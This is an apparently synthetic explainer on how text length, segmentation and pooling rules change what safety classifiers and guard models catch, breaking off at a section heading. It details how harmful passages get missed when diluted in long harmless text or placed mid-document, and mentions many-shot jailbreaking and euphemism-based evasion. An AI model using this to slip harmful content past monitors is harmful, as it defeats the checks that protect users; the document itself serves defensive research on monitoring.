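# How segmentation granularity changes what safety classifiers catch in long model outputs

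## What does a safety classifier score, and how can a long text be divided for it?

A safety classifier is a program that estimates whether text going into or coming out of a large language model is harmful, for example because it explains how to make a weapon or encourages self-harm. Companies that run language models use these classifiers to block replies, send them to a human reviewer, or find accounts that misuse the service. Developers have mostly built and tested them on short texts, but models now write reports of many thousands of words, and agents (models that work through a task by calling tools such as a web browser) leave records that can be even longer. A classifier can give such a text a single score, or it can score each word, sentence or page separately and combine the scores using some rule. The size of the pieces it scores, called the segmentation granularity, affects which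 harmful texts it catches and how many harmless ones it flags by mistake.

An 8,000-word report on the history of industrial chemistry could be harmless except for one 80-word passage that gives working instructions for a poisonous gas. That passage is the harmful span, the contiguous stretch of text that makes the output harmful. The harmful share is the span's length divided by the length of the whole text, here 1%. A careful human reader would call the report harmful because of that passage, but a classifier might not, since the other 7,920 words also affect its score. Dilution is the weakening of a harmful span's effect on the score as the harmless text around it grows.

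### From text to score to flag

A guard model is a language model that its developers have trained or prompted to label text safe or unsafe. *LongGuard* (Chen, Wu and Hu, 2026) defines it as a function that takes a text and returns one of the two labels. When the guard checks a model's output, the text is the user's query followed by the response. The label usually depends on a number, the logit for "unsafe" minus the logit for "safe", where a logit is the raw score a language model gives each word it might produce next. This difference measures how strongly the guard favours one label over the other, and the label is "unsafe" when the difference is above zero. McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues (2025) use much the same method with an ordinary prompted model in *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*. They supply two answers, one calling a conversation high-stakes and the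 other low-stakes, and convert the model's likelihoods for the two into a probability.

Some guards return a verdict but no score. The guard described in OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* takes a written policy and the content, and returns its reasoning and a decision. The Qwen Team (2025), in the *Qwen3Guard Technical Report*, added a third label, "controversial", which an operator can count as safe or unsafe. OpenAI's moderation service returns a yes-or-no flag and a score between 0 and 1 for each category of harm. The difference matters when someone divides a text into pieces, because they can average scores in many ways but can only count verdicts.

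An activation probe scores a text using a language model's activations, the long lists of numbers that represent each token (a word or piece of a word) at each layer as the model processes the text. Alain and Bengio (2016), in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, trained small linear classifiers on the layers of neural networks to measure how well each layer separated the classes. Safety researchers have since used such probes as monitors. The probes of McKenzie and colleagues use the 31st of the 80 layers of Llama-3.3-70B, where each token has 8,192 numbers. In its simplest form, such a probe multiplies each number by a learned weight and adds up the products to give one score per token, which a sigmoid function maps to a value between 0 and 1. Because the monitored model has already computed the activations, the probe adds only about a millionth of the computation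 that medium-sized language-model monitors with comparable performance need. That is a large part of why scoring every token is practical with probes.

A classifier then compares the score with a threshold to decide whether to flag the text. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026), which tests probes on users' prompts rather than the model's outputs, chooses its threshold τ by minimising a weighted sum of false alarms and misses on a validation set, with the most weight on false alarms. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) instead sets the refusal rate in advance, allowing its classifiers to refuse 0.1% of the conversations in WildChat, a collection of ordinary chats with ChatGPT. Both methods fit the threshold to one particular scorer. OpenAI warns developers that policies built on its category scores may need recalibrating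 when it upgrades the model, and the same caution ought to apply when someone changes the length of the pieces or the rule that combines them.

### Counting the errors

Suppose a classifier scores nine texts. The four harmful ones get 0.9, 0.7, 0.4 and 0.2, and the five harmless ones get 0.6, 0.3, 0.15, 0.1 and 0.05. With a threshold of 0.5, it flags three texts, two of them harmful.

Recall is the fraction of harmful texts that the classifier flags, here 2 of 4, or 50%. The miss rate is one minus recall. The false-alarm rate, which many papers call the false positive rate, is the fraction of harmless texts that the classifier flags, here 1 of 5, or 20%. Precision is the fraction of flags that are correct, here 2 of 3. Guard-model papers often report F1, the harmonic mean of precision and recall, which is 0.57 here. Lowering the threshold to 0.25 raises recall to 75% and the false-alarm rate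 to 40%.

AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, does not require a threshold. It is the probability that a randomly chosen harmful text scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one. The example has 4 × 5 = 20 pairs of one harmful and one harmless text, and the harmful text scores higher in 17 of them, so the AUROC is 0.85. A perfect ranking gives 1, and random scores give 0.5 on average.

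Precision depends heavily on how rare harm is. If the four harmful texts arrive among 5,000 harmless ones, a classifier with the same 50% recall and 20% false-alarm rate raises 2 correct flags and 1,000 wrong ones. AUROC does not show this, and it can be high even when recall is poor at the strict thresholds that real services need. The probes of McKenzie and colleagues averaged an AUROC above 0.91 on test sets of user interactions, but at a false-alarm rate of 1% the best probe caught only 43% of the high-stakes cases, and the best language-model monitor caught 55%. For a filter that blocks people's work, recall at a fixed low false-alarm rate is more informative than AUROC.

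### Four choices behind one word

The term "token-level" can describe the unit labeled in training, the unit that receives a score, the amount of surrounding text available to the classifier, or the unit to which the final decision applies. These differ in nearly every real system, though people often conflate them.

Cunningham and colleagues trained their probe with labels on whole exchanges (a user's prompt and the reply), but the probe gives a score at every token. Language models process text from left to right, so the activations at a given token can reflect the prompt and everything else before it, but nothing after it. The decision applies to the response, and a single flag blocks all further content.

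For the streaming version of Qwen3Guard, the Qwen Team also began with labels on whole responses but converted them into token labels before training. They had several models write continuations for each opening stretch of an unsafe response. If at least 85% of the completed texts were unsafe or controversial, and a separate model also judged the opening unsafe on its own, the last token of the opening counted as unsafe. The first such token and all later ones took the label of the whole response. The trained guard scores each token using only the text up to that point, and it flags the response once two tokens in a row are unsafe or controversial. The generative version of Qwen3Guard judges the finished response once.

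Chen and colleagues tested a method they call Chunked Detection. It cuts a text into non-overlapping pieces of 64 to 512 words and submits each one to an existing guard without the neighbouring pieces. It then applies the OR rule, labelling the whole text unsafe if the guard flags any piece.

| System | Label in training | Unit scored | Text available to the scorer | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
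| Probe of Cunningham and colleagues | Whole exchange | Each token | Prompt and reply so far | One flag stops the reply |
| Streaming Qwen3Guard, Qwen Team | Whole response, converted to token labels | Each token | Prompt and reply so far | Two bad tokens in a row fail the reply |
| Generative Qwen3Guard, Qwen Team | Whole prompt or response | Whole response | Conversation and full reply | One verdict on the reply |
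| Chunked Detection, Chen and colleagues | Whole text | Chunk of 64–512 words | That chunk alone | One unsafe chunk fails the text |

The third choice, how much text the classifier can see when it scores, is the easiest to overlook. To compare running times, the Qwen Team also ran the generative guard while the response was being written, resubmitting the entire response so far after every 32 new tokens. Chunked Detection also proceeds chunk by chunk, but its guard sees much less text. Near the end of the 8,000-word report, the resubmitting guard reads nearly 8,000 words, with the added context and dilution that brings, while the chunked guard reads a few hundred at most. The visible text can also include text outside the output, such as the prompt. Cunningham and colleagues found attackers who had a model refer to chemical reagents as "food flavorings", a substitution that a classifier can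 miss if it reads the reply without the prompt.

A classifier's test results can use a different unit of text from the one it scores. The Qwen Team asked annotators to mark the first unsafe sentence because people agree poorly about single tokens. *NExT-Guard* (2026) compares guards that score partial texts during generation, but it reports results for whole texts, counting an example as unsafe if the guard triggers at any time.

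### Ways to cut a text

A segment is any unit that receives its own score. The token is the smallest segment in common use. In English, 8,000 words come to more than 10,000 tokens. Text can also be divided at grammatical boundaries into sentences, which vary in length. If they average 20 words, the report has 400 sentences, and the harmful span fills four of them.

A window is a segment of fixed length. Chunks are windows laid end to end, so the report divides into 100 chunks of 80 words. Sliding windows overlap. Moving an 80-word window forward 40 words at a time gives 199 segments to score, and moving it one word at a time gives 7,921. The extra scoring limits how badly a cut can split the harmful span. A border between two chunks can divide the 80-word span in half, but when windows overlap by half, at least one always contains 60 or more of those words.

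Sometimes a text has to be split because it exceeds the classifier's input limit. Meta's *Llama Prompt Guard 2*, which checks inputs for attacks, can process only 512 tokens at once, so Meta recommends splitting longer prompts and scanning the parts in parallel.

The full record of an agent's messages, tool calls and observations is called a trajectory. It divides naturally into steps, each made up of an action and its result. Steps vary widely in length. One may be a short command with an empty result, and the next may bring in a web page of several thousand words. The coarsest option is to treat the whole text as a single segment.

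### Turning many scores into one

A pooling rule is the function that turns the segment scores s₁, s₂, …, sₙ into one score for the whole text. Two reports with made-up scores can show how much depends on this rule. The first is the chemistry report, divided into 100 chunks, with the harmful span filling exactly one of them. That chunk scores 0.95 and the other 99 score 0.05 each. The second is a harmless report of equal length on the treaties that ban chemical weapons. Because of its subject, 99 of its chunks score 0.10 each, and the remaining chunk, which describes a historical gas attack, scores 0.40.

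| Pooling rule | Formula | Report with harmful span | Harmless report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | (s₁ + … + sₙ) / n | 0.059 | 0.103 |
| Maximum | largest sᵢ | 0.95 | 0.40 |
| Mean of the top k (k = 5) | sum of the k largest sᵢ, divided by k | 0.23 | 0.16 |
| Rolling mean, then maximum (w = 4) | largest value over i of (sᵢ + … + sᵢ₊w₋₁) / w | 0.275 | 0.175 |
| Softmax-weighted mean (φ = 0.1) | Σ exp(sᵢ/φ)·sᵢ / Σ exp(sᵢ/φ) | 0.94 | 0.15 |

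The mean ranks the two reports in the wrong order. One chunk that scores 0.90 above its neighbours raises the mean over 100 chunks by only 0.009, while a slightly suspicious subject raises it by 0.05 because it affects every chunk. The maximum ranks the reports correctly, but it would fail if a single harmless chunk, perhaps a quoted threat, scored 0.96, which is more likely in a longer text. Applying the OR rule with threshold τ is equivalent to comparing the maximum with τ.

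Each of the other three rules has a setting that moves it between the maximum and the mean. It reduces to the maximum when k = 1, w = 1 or φ is close to zero, and to the mean when k = n, w = n or φ is very large. Readers therefore need to know a rule's setting as well as its name to tell how it behaves. In the example, the top-k mean ranks the reports correctly up to k = 11, ties them at k = 12 and ranks them in the wrong order after that. The softmax-weighted mean with φ = 1 gives 0.072 to the harmful report and 0.104 to the harmless one, which is hardly better than the plain mean.

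The rolling mean is the only one of the five rules that uses the order of the scores, and it is most useful when each token has its own score. Suppose every token in the harmful span scores 0.7, and one harmless token elsewhere scores 0.99 among neighbours at 0.05. The plain maximum picks the harmless token. Averaged over 16 tokens, that token's score falls to about 0.11, while the harmful span stays at 0.7. Cunningham and colleagues smooth their probe's scores over 16 tokens in training for this reason, and McKenzie and colleagues tested a rolling mean over 40. Qwen3Guard requires two bad tokens in a row, which is a cruder protection against isolated high scores.

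An attention probe learns one set of parameters for scoring each token and another for weighting it. Probes tend to pool raw scores and then apply the sigmoid. Compared with applying the sigmoid to each token's score first, this can change how texts rank by mean score, but not by maximum score.

A mean-pooled linear probe gives the same result whether it averages thousands of token scores or scores the average activation once. A guard model that reads all 8,000 words in one pass has no explicit pooling rule. How much weight the 80 harmful words carry against the other 7,920 depends on what happens inside the network, and has to be measured.

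## Does scoring a whole text miss short harmful passages, and why?

Most guard models miss short harmful passages when they score a whole text, and they miss more as the surrounding text grows. The fullest measurements come from Chen and colleagues, who hid short labelled samples in long harmless texts and counted how often each guard gave the whole text the sample's label. They also examined the internals of six of the guards and concluded that the surrounding text draws the network's attention away from the harmful passage. This explanation has good support, but it doesn't account for all of the misses.

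### Short samples in long harmless texts

The samples came from 17 public benchmarks for guard models and include both user prompts, such as requests for help with a crime, and model responses. For filler, Chen and colleagues took 500,000 English Wikipedia articles, joined their sentences into passages of at most 2,048 characters, ran a set of guards over every passage and discarded those that any guard flagged. They then assembled texts of eight lengths, doubling from 256 to 32,768 words, and placed the sample at the beginning, at the end, or a quarter, half or three quarters of the way through. This gave 30,400 texts, of which 17,600 contain an unsafe sample. Because 63% of the texts test prompts and 37% test responses, averages over both give more weight to prompts.

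Two of the 13 guards are the generative and streaming versions of Qwen3Guard. Each counts twice, once with its "controversial" label read as unsafe (strict) and once as safe (loose), which makes 15 configurations. Average recall on unsafe samples fell by 50 percentage points between the shortest texts and the longest. The table gives recall in percent for six configurations, with the mean of all 15 in the last row.

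| Guard | 256 words | 1,024 | 4,096 | 16,384 | 32,768 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-SafeGuard-20B | 83.7 | 81.6 | 81.3 | 78.6 | 68.9 |
| PolyGuard-7B | 91.9 | 89.2 | 87.0 | 74.4 | 50.3 |
| Qwen3Guard-Gen-8B (strict) | 87.9 | 84.6 | 80.0 | 62.8 | 33.5 |
| LlamaGuard3-8B | 66.1 | 37.7 | 25.9 | 15.7 | 14.5 |
| NemotronGuardV2-8B | 64.4 | 47.3 | 17.1 | 21.7 | 25.1 |
| WildGuard-7B | 86.4 | 76.3 | 13.7 | 2.3 | 0.1 |
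| Mean of all 15 | 73.1 | 60.8 | 43.8 | 31.2 | 23.0 |

More than half of the loss has happened by 4,096 words, which is well within the length of reports that models now write. The 8,000-word chemistry report would fall between the third and fourth columns, where the average guard catches between 44% and 31% of unsafe samples.

Recall on safe samples, which is one minus the false-alarm rate, changed by only about one point on average, but the changes went in both directions. In 11 of the 15 configurations, the guards flagged fewer harmless texts at the greatest length than at the shortest. In the other four they appeared to flag more, but much of this came from answers in the wrong format, which Chen and colleagues counted as errors whichever label was correct. At 32,768 words, 36% of NemotronGuardV3's outputs and 40% of WildGuard's were unreadable in this way. WildGuard's near-total collapse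 is therefore partly a formatting failure. An operator would notice unreadable outputs, but would get no such warning when a guard labels a harmful text "safe" in the correct format.

The drift towards "safe" in the other 11 configurations may come partly from a threshold that is too high for long texts, but LlamaGuard3 also appears to get worse at telling harmful texts from harmless ones. Between 256 and 32,768 words, its recall fell from 66.1% to 14.5% and its false-alarm rate fell from 7.9% to 1.75%. If its scores for the two kinds of text follow normal curves of equal width, the centres of the curves are 1.83 standard deviations apart at 256 words and 1.05 apart at 32,768. Lowering the threshold would recover some recall at the longest length, but it would not restore the lost separation.

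GPT-OSS-SafeGuard is the clearest exception. Its recall fell 15 points, but it still caught 69% of the unsafe samples in the longest texts. It writes out its reasoning before it decides, but that alone doesn't explain the result, because GuardReasoner and NemotronReasoning do the same and lost 44 and 63 points. Recall also doesn't always fall monotonically, although Chen and colleagues say it does for every guard. In their figures, NemotronGuardV2 is at its lowest around 4,096 words and eight points higher at 32,768. NemotronGuardV3 and LlamaGuard4 also recover slightly at the end.

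### What repeating the sample separates

In this test, longer texts also have a smaller harmful share. To separate the effects of length and dilution, Chen and colleagues built another 8,800 texts by repeating each unsafe sample until it filled the required length, so nearly all of each text was harmful. Recall still fell from 85.4% at 256 words to 67.5% at 32,768, a drop of 17.9 points. With harmless filler, it fell from 76.0% to 25.1%, a drop of 50.9 points. (The filler percentages differ slightly from the table's bottom row because they leave out Qwen3Guard's loose settings.) Chen and colleagues can attribute the difference of 33 points, about two thirds of the loss with filler, to dilution.

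Two thirds is a rough figure. A control that lengthens a text has to change either the amount of harm or the share of harm, and this one lets the amount grow. A 100-word sample appears more than 300 times in a text of 32,768 words, and the extra copies could offset some of the recall lost to length itself. But a text of 300 identical passages is unlike anything a guard normally receives, which could lower recall for reasons unrelated to length.

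Researchers disagree about whether length alone harms language models. *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval* (2025) reports that five models lost between 13.9% and 85% of their performance on mathematics, question answering and coding as the input grew, even when they could retrieve everything relevant. The loss persisted when the experimenters masked the irrelevant tokens so that the models could attend only to the relevant ones. Liu (2026), in *Length Is Cheap, Competition Is Not*, reproduced the masking effect but questions whether length causes it. When Liu hid 32,000 tokens of neutral filler from a small Qwen model and left the position numbers unchanged, accuracy at looking up a stated fact fell by 46 points. Accuracy did not fall when the same filler was left visible. Masking creates long gaps between positions that do not occur in training, and those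 gaps may cause the loss. The one-third of the guards' loss that dilution does not explain could come from length itself, from exceeding the range of positions a guard learned, or from the oddity of the repeated texts.

### Share, position and filler

Recall also falls as the harmful share of the text shrinks. For model responses, it was 83.5% when the harmful sample made up at least half the text and 33.6% when it made up less than 0.5%. For prompts, it fell from 73.7% to 31.7%, so the drop was at least as large for responses as for prompts. Small shares occur mainly in long texts, so these figures do not separate the effect of share from that of length any better than the main results do.

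The position of the harmful sample matters more as the text grows. In responses, a sample at the beginning was the easiest to catch at every length, while one at the end was no easier to catch than one in the middle. The average advantage of the two ends over the three middle positions rose from almost nothing at 256 words to 18 points at 16,384. In prompts, samples at both ends were easier to catch, and the advantage reached 31 points before recall on samples at the end fell from 55% to 31% in the longest texts. Chen and colleagues link the difference between prompts and responses to the format in which guards receive text. A guard judging a reply may have learned to rely mainly on the opening, where a model usually refuses or complies. An output that starts as an ordinary report and turns harmful halfway through would then be close to the worst case.

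Guards caught slightly more harmful samples when the filler was on a related subject. Each sample appeared both with random Wikipedia passages and with the passages most similar to it, and average recall was 1.7 to 4.5 points higher with the similar ones. The effect was two to three times as large for responses as for prompts. Chen and colleagues call this priming and argue that related text keeps the subject of risk active, which makes the harmful sample easier to recognise. But recall would also rise if related filler made guards more likely to flag anything on a sensitive subject, as with the harmless report on chemical weapons treaties. Separating the two explanations would require false-alarm rates for harmless samples in each kind of filler.

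The decline also occurs outside encyclopedia prose. Chen and colleagues placed 800 of the samples in three other kinds of filler and tested six guards. Mean recall fell from 68.7% to 27.3% in ordinary chatbot conversations, from 83.7% to 49.0% in computer code and from 71.7% to 38.7% in Chinese Wikipedia text. Each figure is based on about 50 unsafe texts per length, so the ranking of the three fillers is uncertain, but all three drops are large.

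Adding even a little harmless text can also change a verdict. She, Peterson and colleagues (2025), in *RAG Makes Guardrails Brittle?*, studied retrieval-augmented generation, in which a system adds documents to the user's query before the model answers. They gave five guards the same model response twice, once with the plain query and once with five harmless Wikipedia documents added to the query. The verdict changed in 8.4% of cases. In a hand-labelled sample of 150 changes, 64% went from right to wrong. A single document caused most of the changes, and using up to ten added few more, so She and colleagues doubt that length is the main cause. The softmax arithmetic below also casts doubt on length, because a few hundred extra words should take very little attention from a response. Over this short range, the presence of documents or the template that introduces them seems a more likely cause.

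She and colleagues also found that documents relevant to the query changed the verdicts of most of the output guards more often than random documents did, by 1.4 to 2.6 points. This seems at odds with the other study, where related filler helped slightly. However, the studies used different measures, and a changed verdict can go in either direction. She and colleagues also put the documents in the query and left the response intact.

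### Finding harmful sentences, and training on long texts

A guard can fail to flag a long text because it doesn't detect the harmful passage, or because it detects the passage but classifies the whole text as acceptable. Ghorbanpour and Fraser (2025), in *Evaluating the Sensitivity of LLMs to Harmful Contents in Long Input*, tested something closer to detection. They gave three general-purpose models of 7 to 8 billion parameters a numbered list of sentences, mostly from social media, and asked them to list the numbers of the hateful, offensive or toxic ones. They used inputs of 600 to 6,000 tokens, with some longer tests, and ran each setting 128 times with different sentences.

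Adding harmless sentences while keeping the number of harmful ones fixed lowered both recall and precision in all three models. The proportion of sentences the models listed as harmful stayed close to the true proportion, but they increasingly picked the wrong sentences. Harmful sentences were generally easiest to find at the beginning and hardest to find at the end, which partly agrees with the pattern for responses in the guard tests.

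Ghorbanpour and Fraser also gave the models each sentence by itself, so their study directly compares two granularities. On a set of toxic comments, Llama-3 caught 98% of the toxic sentences this way, but only 28% of its flags were correct, because it flagged 37% of all sentences when 11% were toxic. The surrounding text in long lists suppressed wrong flags as well as correct ones, so recall was lower than for single sentences but precision was sometimes higher. When only 5% to 10% of sentences were hateful or offensive, judging them in a long list balanced errors on harmful and harmless sentences slightly better than judging them one at a time.

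When given single sentences, Qwen2.5 caught 89% of explicit hate speech but 69% of implicit hate speech, and explicit hate speech was also easier to catch in long lists. All of these lists were random mixtures, so harmful passages may be easier to find in them than in a coherent document, where a harmful passage continues the argument around it.

The most encouraging result comes from *AprielGuard* (Kasundra, Praharaj and colleagues, 2025), which describes an 8-billion-parameter guard that the software company ServiceNow trained on examples of up to 32,000 tokens. For their long-context benchmark, the developers inserted policy-violating statements or attacks at different depths in harmless conversations, incident reports and documents from retrieval systems. The 282 texts run from 8,000 to 32,000 tokens, and about half contain something malicious. The guard reached 96% recall on safety risks,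 with a 1% false-alarm rate.

That is far above anything in the table, but the two tests are hard to compare because Kasundra and colleagues ran no other guard on their benchmark and do not give the harmful share of the texts. Their guard did better on this benchmark than on their collection of public benchmarks of mostly short texts, where it had 89% recall and an 11% false-alarm rate. This suggests that the inserted passages were fairly easy to spot. Still, the result is some evidence that guard models don't have to fail on long texts. When the same guard wrote out its reasoning first, its recall on the long texts dropped from 96% to 78%, which is another reason to doubt that written reasoning protects against dilution.

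### How attention thins out

All of these guards are transformers, networks in which each token gathers information from other tokens through components called attention heads. At a given token, a head assigns every token it can read a score, the attention logit. The softmax function then turns the scores e₁, e₂, …, eₙ into weights that add up to 1:

weight of token j = exp(eⱼ) / (exp(e₁) + … + exp(eₙ))

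The head averages the tokens' value vectors using these weights. A harmful span affects its output through the span's share of the total weight, which depends on the rest of the text.

Suppose each token in an 80-token harmful span scores 5 points above every filler token. Since exp(5) is about 148, each harmful token has the weight of about 148 filler tokens, and the whole span has the weight of about 11,870. In a text of n tokens, the span's share of the total weight is 11,870 / (11,870 + n − 80).

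| Tokens in the text | Share of attention on the 80 harmful tokens |
|---|---|
| 256 | 98.5% |
| 2,000 | 86% |
| 8,000 | 60% |
| 32,000 | 27% |

The attention head gives each harmful token 148 times the weight of a filler token at every text length. At 32,000 tokens, the harmful span still gets over 100 times the attention its length alone would give it, but nearly three quarters of the head's output comes from filler.

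The lead would have to grow from 5 points to 10.2 to restore the original 98.5% at 32,000 tokens. *Long-Context Generalization with Sparse Attention* (2025) derives the general rule that the lead softmax needs to hold its focus grows with the logarithm of the text's length. It proposes replacing softmax with a function that can give low-scoring tokens a weight of exactly zero. *Can Language Models Actually Retrieve In-Context?* (2026) attributes failures in searching very large document collections to the same effect. One remedy it tests multiplies the scores by the logarithm of the collection's size, so that the lead grows at the rate the rule requires.

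In *Softmax is not Enough (for Sharp Size Generalisation)*, Veličković, Perivolaropoulos and colleagues (2024) proved that attention must eventually lose some focus as a text gets longer. If the highest and lowest scores in a head differ by at most δ, no token can have a weight above exp(δ)/n, which shrinks towards zero as the number of tokens, n, grows. They also proved that a transformer with a finite vocabulary always has such a limit on its scores. The larger δ is, the longer a text can be before the limit matters. On a file of computer code of about 4,000 tokens, they measured an average spread of 5.7 points across the heads of one Gemma model and 5.8 in a larger one, so a 5-point lead is about as much as an average head can give. Individual heads reached 14.8 and 32.7. A head that gave the harmful span a 10-point lead would keep 98% of its attention there even at 32,000 tokens. At realistic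 lengths, a few sharp heads could therefore in principle prevent the problem.

The calculation also assumes that all filler scores equally low, but real text does not. Liu tested five models of at most 3 billion parameters on sentences such as "The secret code of the river is 4821", buried in other text. Filler made of random words and numbers barely reduced accuracy, and one model stayed at 96% to 100% up to 32,000 tokens. When the filler was instead sentences of the same form, some of which gave the river a different code, accuracy fell to between 11% and 21%. Across 126,473 trials, the attention left on the correct sentence explained 35% to 58% of the variation in the models' losses, while the logarithm of length explained 2% to 8%.

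Neutral filler does no harm in this test, but Wikipedia text lowers guards' recall by about 50 points, probably partly because the tasks differ. Liu's question includes the river's name, so an attention head can look for an exact match, whereas a guard's instructions list only broad categories of harm. A harmful passage that a guard must recognise by its meaning probably stands out less from ordinary prose, so the guard would start to miss it at shorter text lengths.

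### From attention to verdict

Chen and colleagues measured how the last input token, where the guard produces its verdict, divided its attention among the harmful sample, the filler and the fixed text of the guard's template in six guards. Averaged over all heads and layers, the sample's share fell by a factor of 3.0 to 5.1 between 256 and 32,768 words, while the filler's share rose. The drop in the worked example, from 98.5% to 27%, is a factor of 3.6. This match is partly a coincidence, because the measured averages combine heads that focus their attention narrowly with heads that spread it widely. In the texts made of repeated samples, attention to harmful content was higher at the greatest length than at the shortest.

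Each guard's verdict depends on a logit difference. With harmless filler, this difference shrank on average in all six guards, and for several of them it fell below zero on many texts. With repeated samples, it mostly held steady or rose slightly.

Attention, margin and recall fall together, which could be because each causes the next or simply because text length affects all three. To test this, Chen and colleagues computed partial correlations, which measure how closely two quantities agree after removing what length predicts about each. Across 48 combinations of guard and length, these were 0.65 between attention and margin, 0.83 between margin and recall, and 0.56 between attention and recall. The correlations rule out length as the sole common cause, but the 48 points come from only six guards and are far from independent. For instance, a guard trained on more long text might have better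 attention, wider margins and higher recall without the better attention causing the other two. Chen and colleagues do not claim causation.

Interventions give stronger evidence. In texts of 8,192 words and more, Chen and colleagues blocked attention to everything except the harmful sample and the template, and mean recall rose from 47.8% to 70.2%. When they left only an equal amount of random filler visible instead, recall fell to 24.0%. Shortening the visible text therefore does not produce the gain unless the harmful part stays visible. If masking disturbs guards as it disturbed Liu's model, 70.2% may understate their recall on the sample alone.

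When the guards could not attend to anything harmful, they still called 24.0% of the texts unsafe, a result that deserves more discussion than it gets in the paper. Masking may have caused some of these verdicts, but the result raises the possibility that part of the 47.8% recall on complete texts also comes from flags unrelated to the harmful sample.

In a narrower intervention, Chen and colleagues strengthened attention to the harmful sample in selected heads only. In each guard, the 5% of heads that attended most to the sample carried between 28% and 52% of all the attention it received. To select heads, they ranked them by the ratio of attention per token on the sample to attention per token on the filler, and chose the top 5% across all lengths. (In the worked example this ratio is 148 at every length.) Most of these heads lie between 40% and 70% of the way through the network. The general-purpose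 models from which developers built the guards already had largely the same heads, and safety training strengthened them.

Multiplying these heads' attention to the sample by 2, 4 and 8, then rescaling the weights to add up to 1, raised mean recall by 1.5, 3.8 and 6.4 points. The same change in randomly chosen heads had almost no effect, so attention in these heads does influence the verdict. The influence is limited, since an eightfold boost recovered only a small part of the recall the guards had lost.

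### Sharpening the heads

That boost requires the location of the harmful sample, which a filter in use doesn't have. Chen and colleagues turned it into a method that doesn't need the location, attention-head sharpening, which divides all attention logits in the selected heads by a temperature τ below 1. With τ = 0.5, every gap between logits doubles. The 5-point lead in the worked example becomes 10 points, and the harmful span's share of attention at 32,000 tokens rises from 27% to 98%.

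Sharpening helps only if the head already ranks the right tokens highest. Suppose one harmless token, perhaps an alarming word in a quotation, scores 8 points above the filler, while 80 harmful tokens each score 5 points above it. Before sharpening, the harmful tokens together have about four times the harmless token's weight. After sharpening with τ = 0.5, the harmless token has about five times their combined weight. Veličković and colleagues warn of the same danger when a model's attention is too sharp and the wrong item scores highest.

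In the full method, a lookup table sets the number of heads and the temperature based on the text's length and whether it is a prompt or a response. The method keeps any "unsafe" verdict from the unmodified guard. Averaged over six guards and five test sets, the main measure (F1 or recall, depending on the set) rose by 12.6 points. The smallest gain was 1.3 points for PolyGuard, whose unmodified scores on these sets were already between 76 and 100, and the largest was 28.1 for NemotronGuardV2. At 32,768 words, the best single setting raised mean F1 from 40.2 to 56.2, still far below the 82.7 that unmodified guards reached at 256 words. The most aggressive setting lowered F1 on the shortest texts to 79.0.

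The false-alarm rate rose from 16.9% to 21.9% on the main test, but it fell on two sets of model responses padded to up to 16,384 words, from 26% to 20% and from 25% to 16%. Since sharpening never overturns an "unsafe" verdict, this improvement presumably comes from harmless texts for which the guard first gave an unreadable answer and then a proper one. Sharpening requires the guard to process about 1.5 to 1.8 times as many tokens, and it works only for operators who have access to the guard's weights. Cutting the text into chunks, the other remedy Chen and colleagues tested, increased recall more but caused more false alarms.

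### How far dilution explains real failures

Most of this evidence comes from texts that researchers assembled from unrelated parts. Chen and colleagues gave each long text the same label as the sample it was built from. This is reasonable for bomb-making instructions, which are as dangerous in an encyclopedia as anywhere else, but less obviously right for an insult or a hateful remark, because the surrounding text can turn it into a quotation or an example. Some of the verdicts they count as misses could therefore be defensible readings of the whole text.

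Their filler is also cleaner than ordinary harmless text, because they removed every passage that any of several guards flagged. Real reports on crime, medicine or war contain many passages that filter would remove. The nearly constant recall on safe samples is therefore weak evidence of how often guards would flag long harmless texts on such subjects.

Dilution cannot explain every failure on long inputs either. Some come from the length itself or from the guard failing to follow its instructions. One of their test sets uses many-shot jailbreaking, an attack that puts a long series of harmful example exchanges before the real request. These prompts contain little harmless text, but mean recall still fell from 93.3% on the shortest to 39.4% on the longest. Part of the drop came from one guard, YuFeng-XGuard, which answered in an unreadable format 88% of the time because it followed the examples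 in the prompt instead of its instructions.

Naturally occurring long texts may also contain more harm than the chemistry report does. *Auditing and Adapting kNNGuard for Long-Context Prompts* (Ronchetti, 2026) found that in harmful prompts of more than 1,000 tokens from a public safety dataset, the first, middle and last 256 tokens each revealed the harm about equally well. A classifier can fail on such prompts for other reasons, but they contain little harmless text to dilute the signal. The chemistry report is mostly harmless text, and none of these studies measured how often harmful model outputs resemble it or the long prompts.

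## How fast do false alarms grow when one flagged piece flags the whole text?

Cutting a long text into pieces is the simplest way to counter dilution. In the chemistry report, the harmful span fills one 80-word chunk, and flagging that chunk is enough to flag the report. But every harmless chunk is another chance for a false alarm. A harmless report of the same length has 100 chunks, and under the OR rule a false alarm on any one of them flags the whole report.

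### The arithmetic of the OR rule

Suppose a harmless text has N segments, and the classifier flags each of them with probability p, independently of the others. The text avoids a false alarm only if all N segments pass. Each passes with probability 1 − p, so all of them pass with probability (1 − p)^N. The false-alarm rate for the whole text is therefore

1 − (1 − p)^N

| False-alarm rate per segment (p) | 10 segments | 128 segments | 512 segments |
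|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 0.1% | 1.3% | 5.0% |
| 0.1% | 1.0% | 12.0% | 40.1% |
| 1% | 9.6% | 72.4% | 99.4% |
| 5% | 40.1% | 99.9% | nearly 100% |

A classifier that wrongly flags one harmless segment in a thousand flags 12% of harmless texts with 128 segments. Lowering that 12% to 1% requires a per-segment false alarm rate p of 1 − 0.99^(1/128), or about 0.008%, which is roughly one segment in 12,700.

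The formula depends on the classifier's mistakes being independent across segments, which is rarely true in real texts. *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* (Gao, 2026) gives limits that hold without independence. The false alarm rate for the whole text can be as low as p, if the classifier flags either every segment of a text or none, and as high as Np (capped at 100%), if no text contains more than one mistake. With p = 0.1% and 128 segments, the limits are 0.1% and 12.8%. The rate under independence is close to the upper limit when p is small, so the formula then gives a cautious estimate.

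The formula came fairly close to the observed rate in one experiment with agents. In *Pre-Crime for Agents, at the Last Second*, Raghav (2026) had one agent press another for up to 20 rounds to reveal a secret, such as an access token. A probe read the second agent's activations just before each of its outputs, with a threshold that flagged 5% of calls in harmless control episodes. Episodes in which the agent kept the secret had a median of 23 scored calls, so if flags were independent, about 69% of these episodes would have at least one. The probe flagged only 59% because its flags clustered in the same episodes.

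### Chunked detection on six guards

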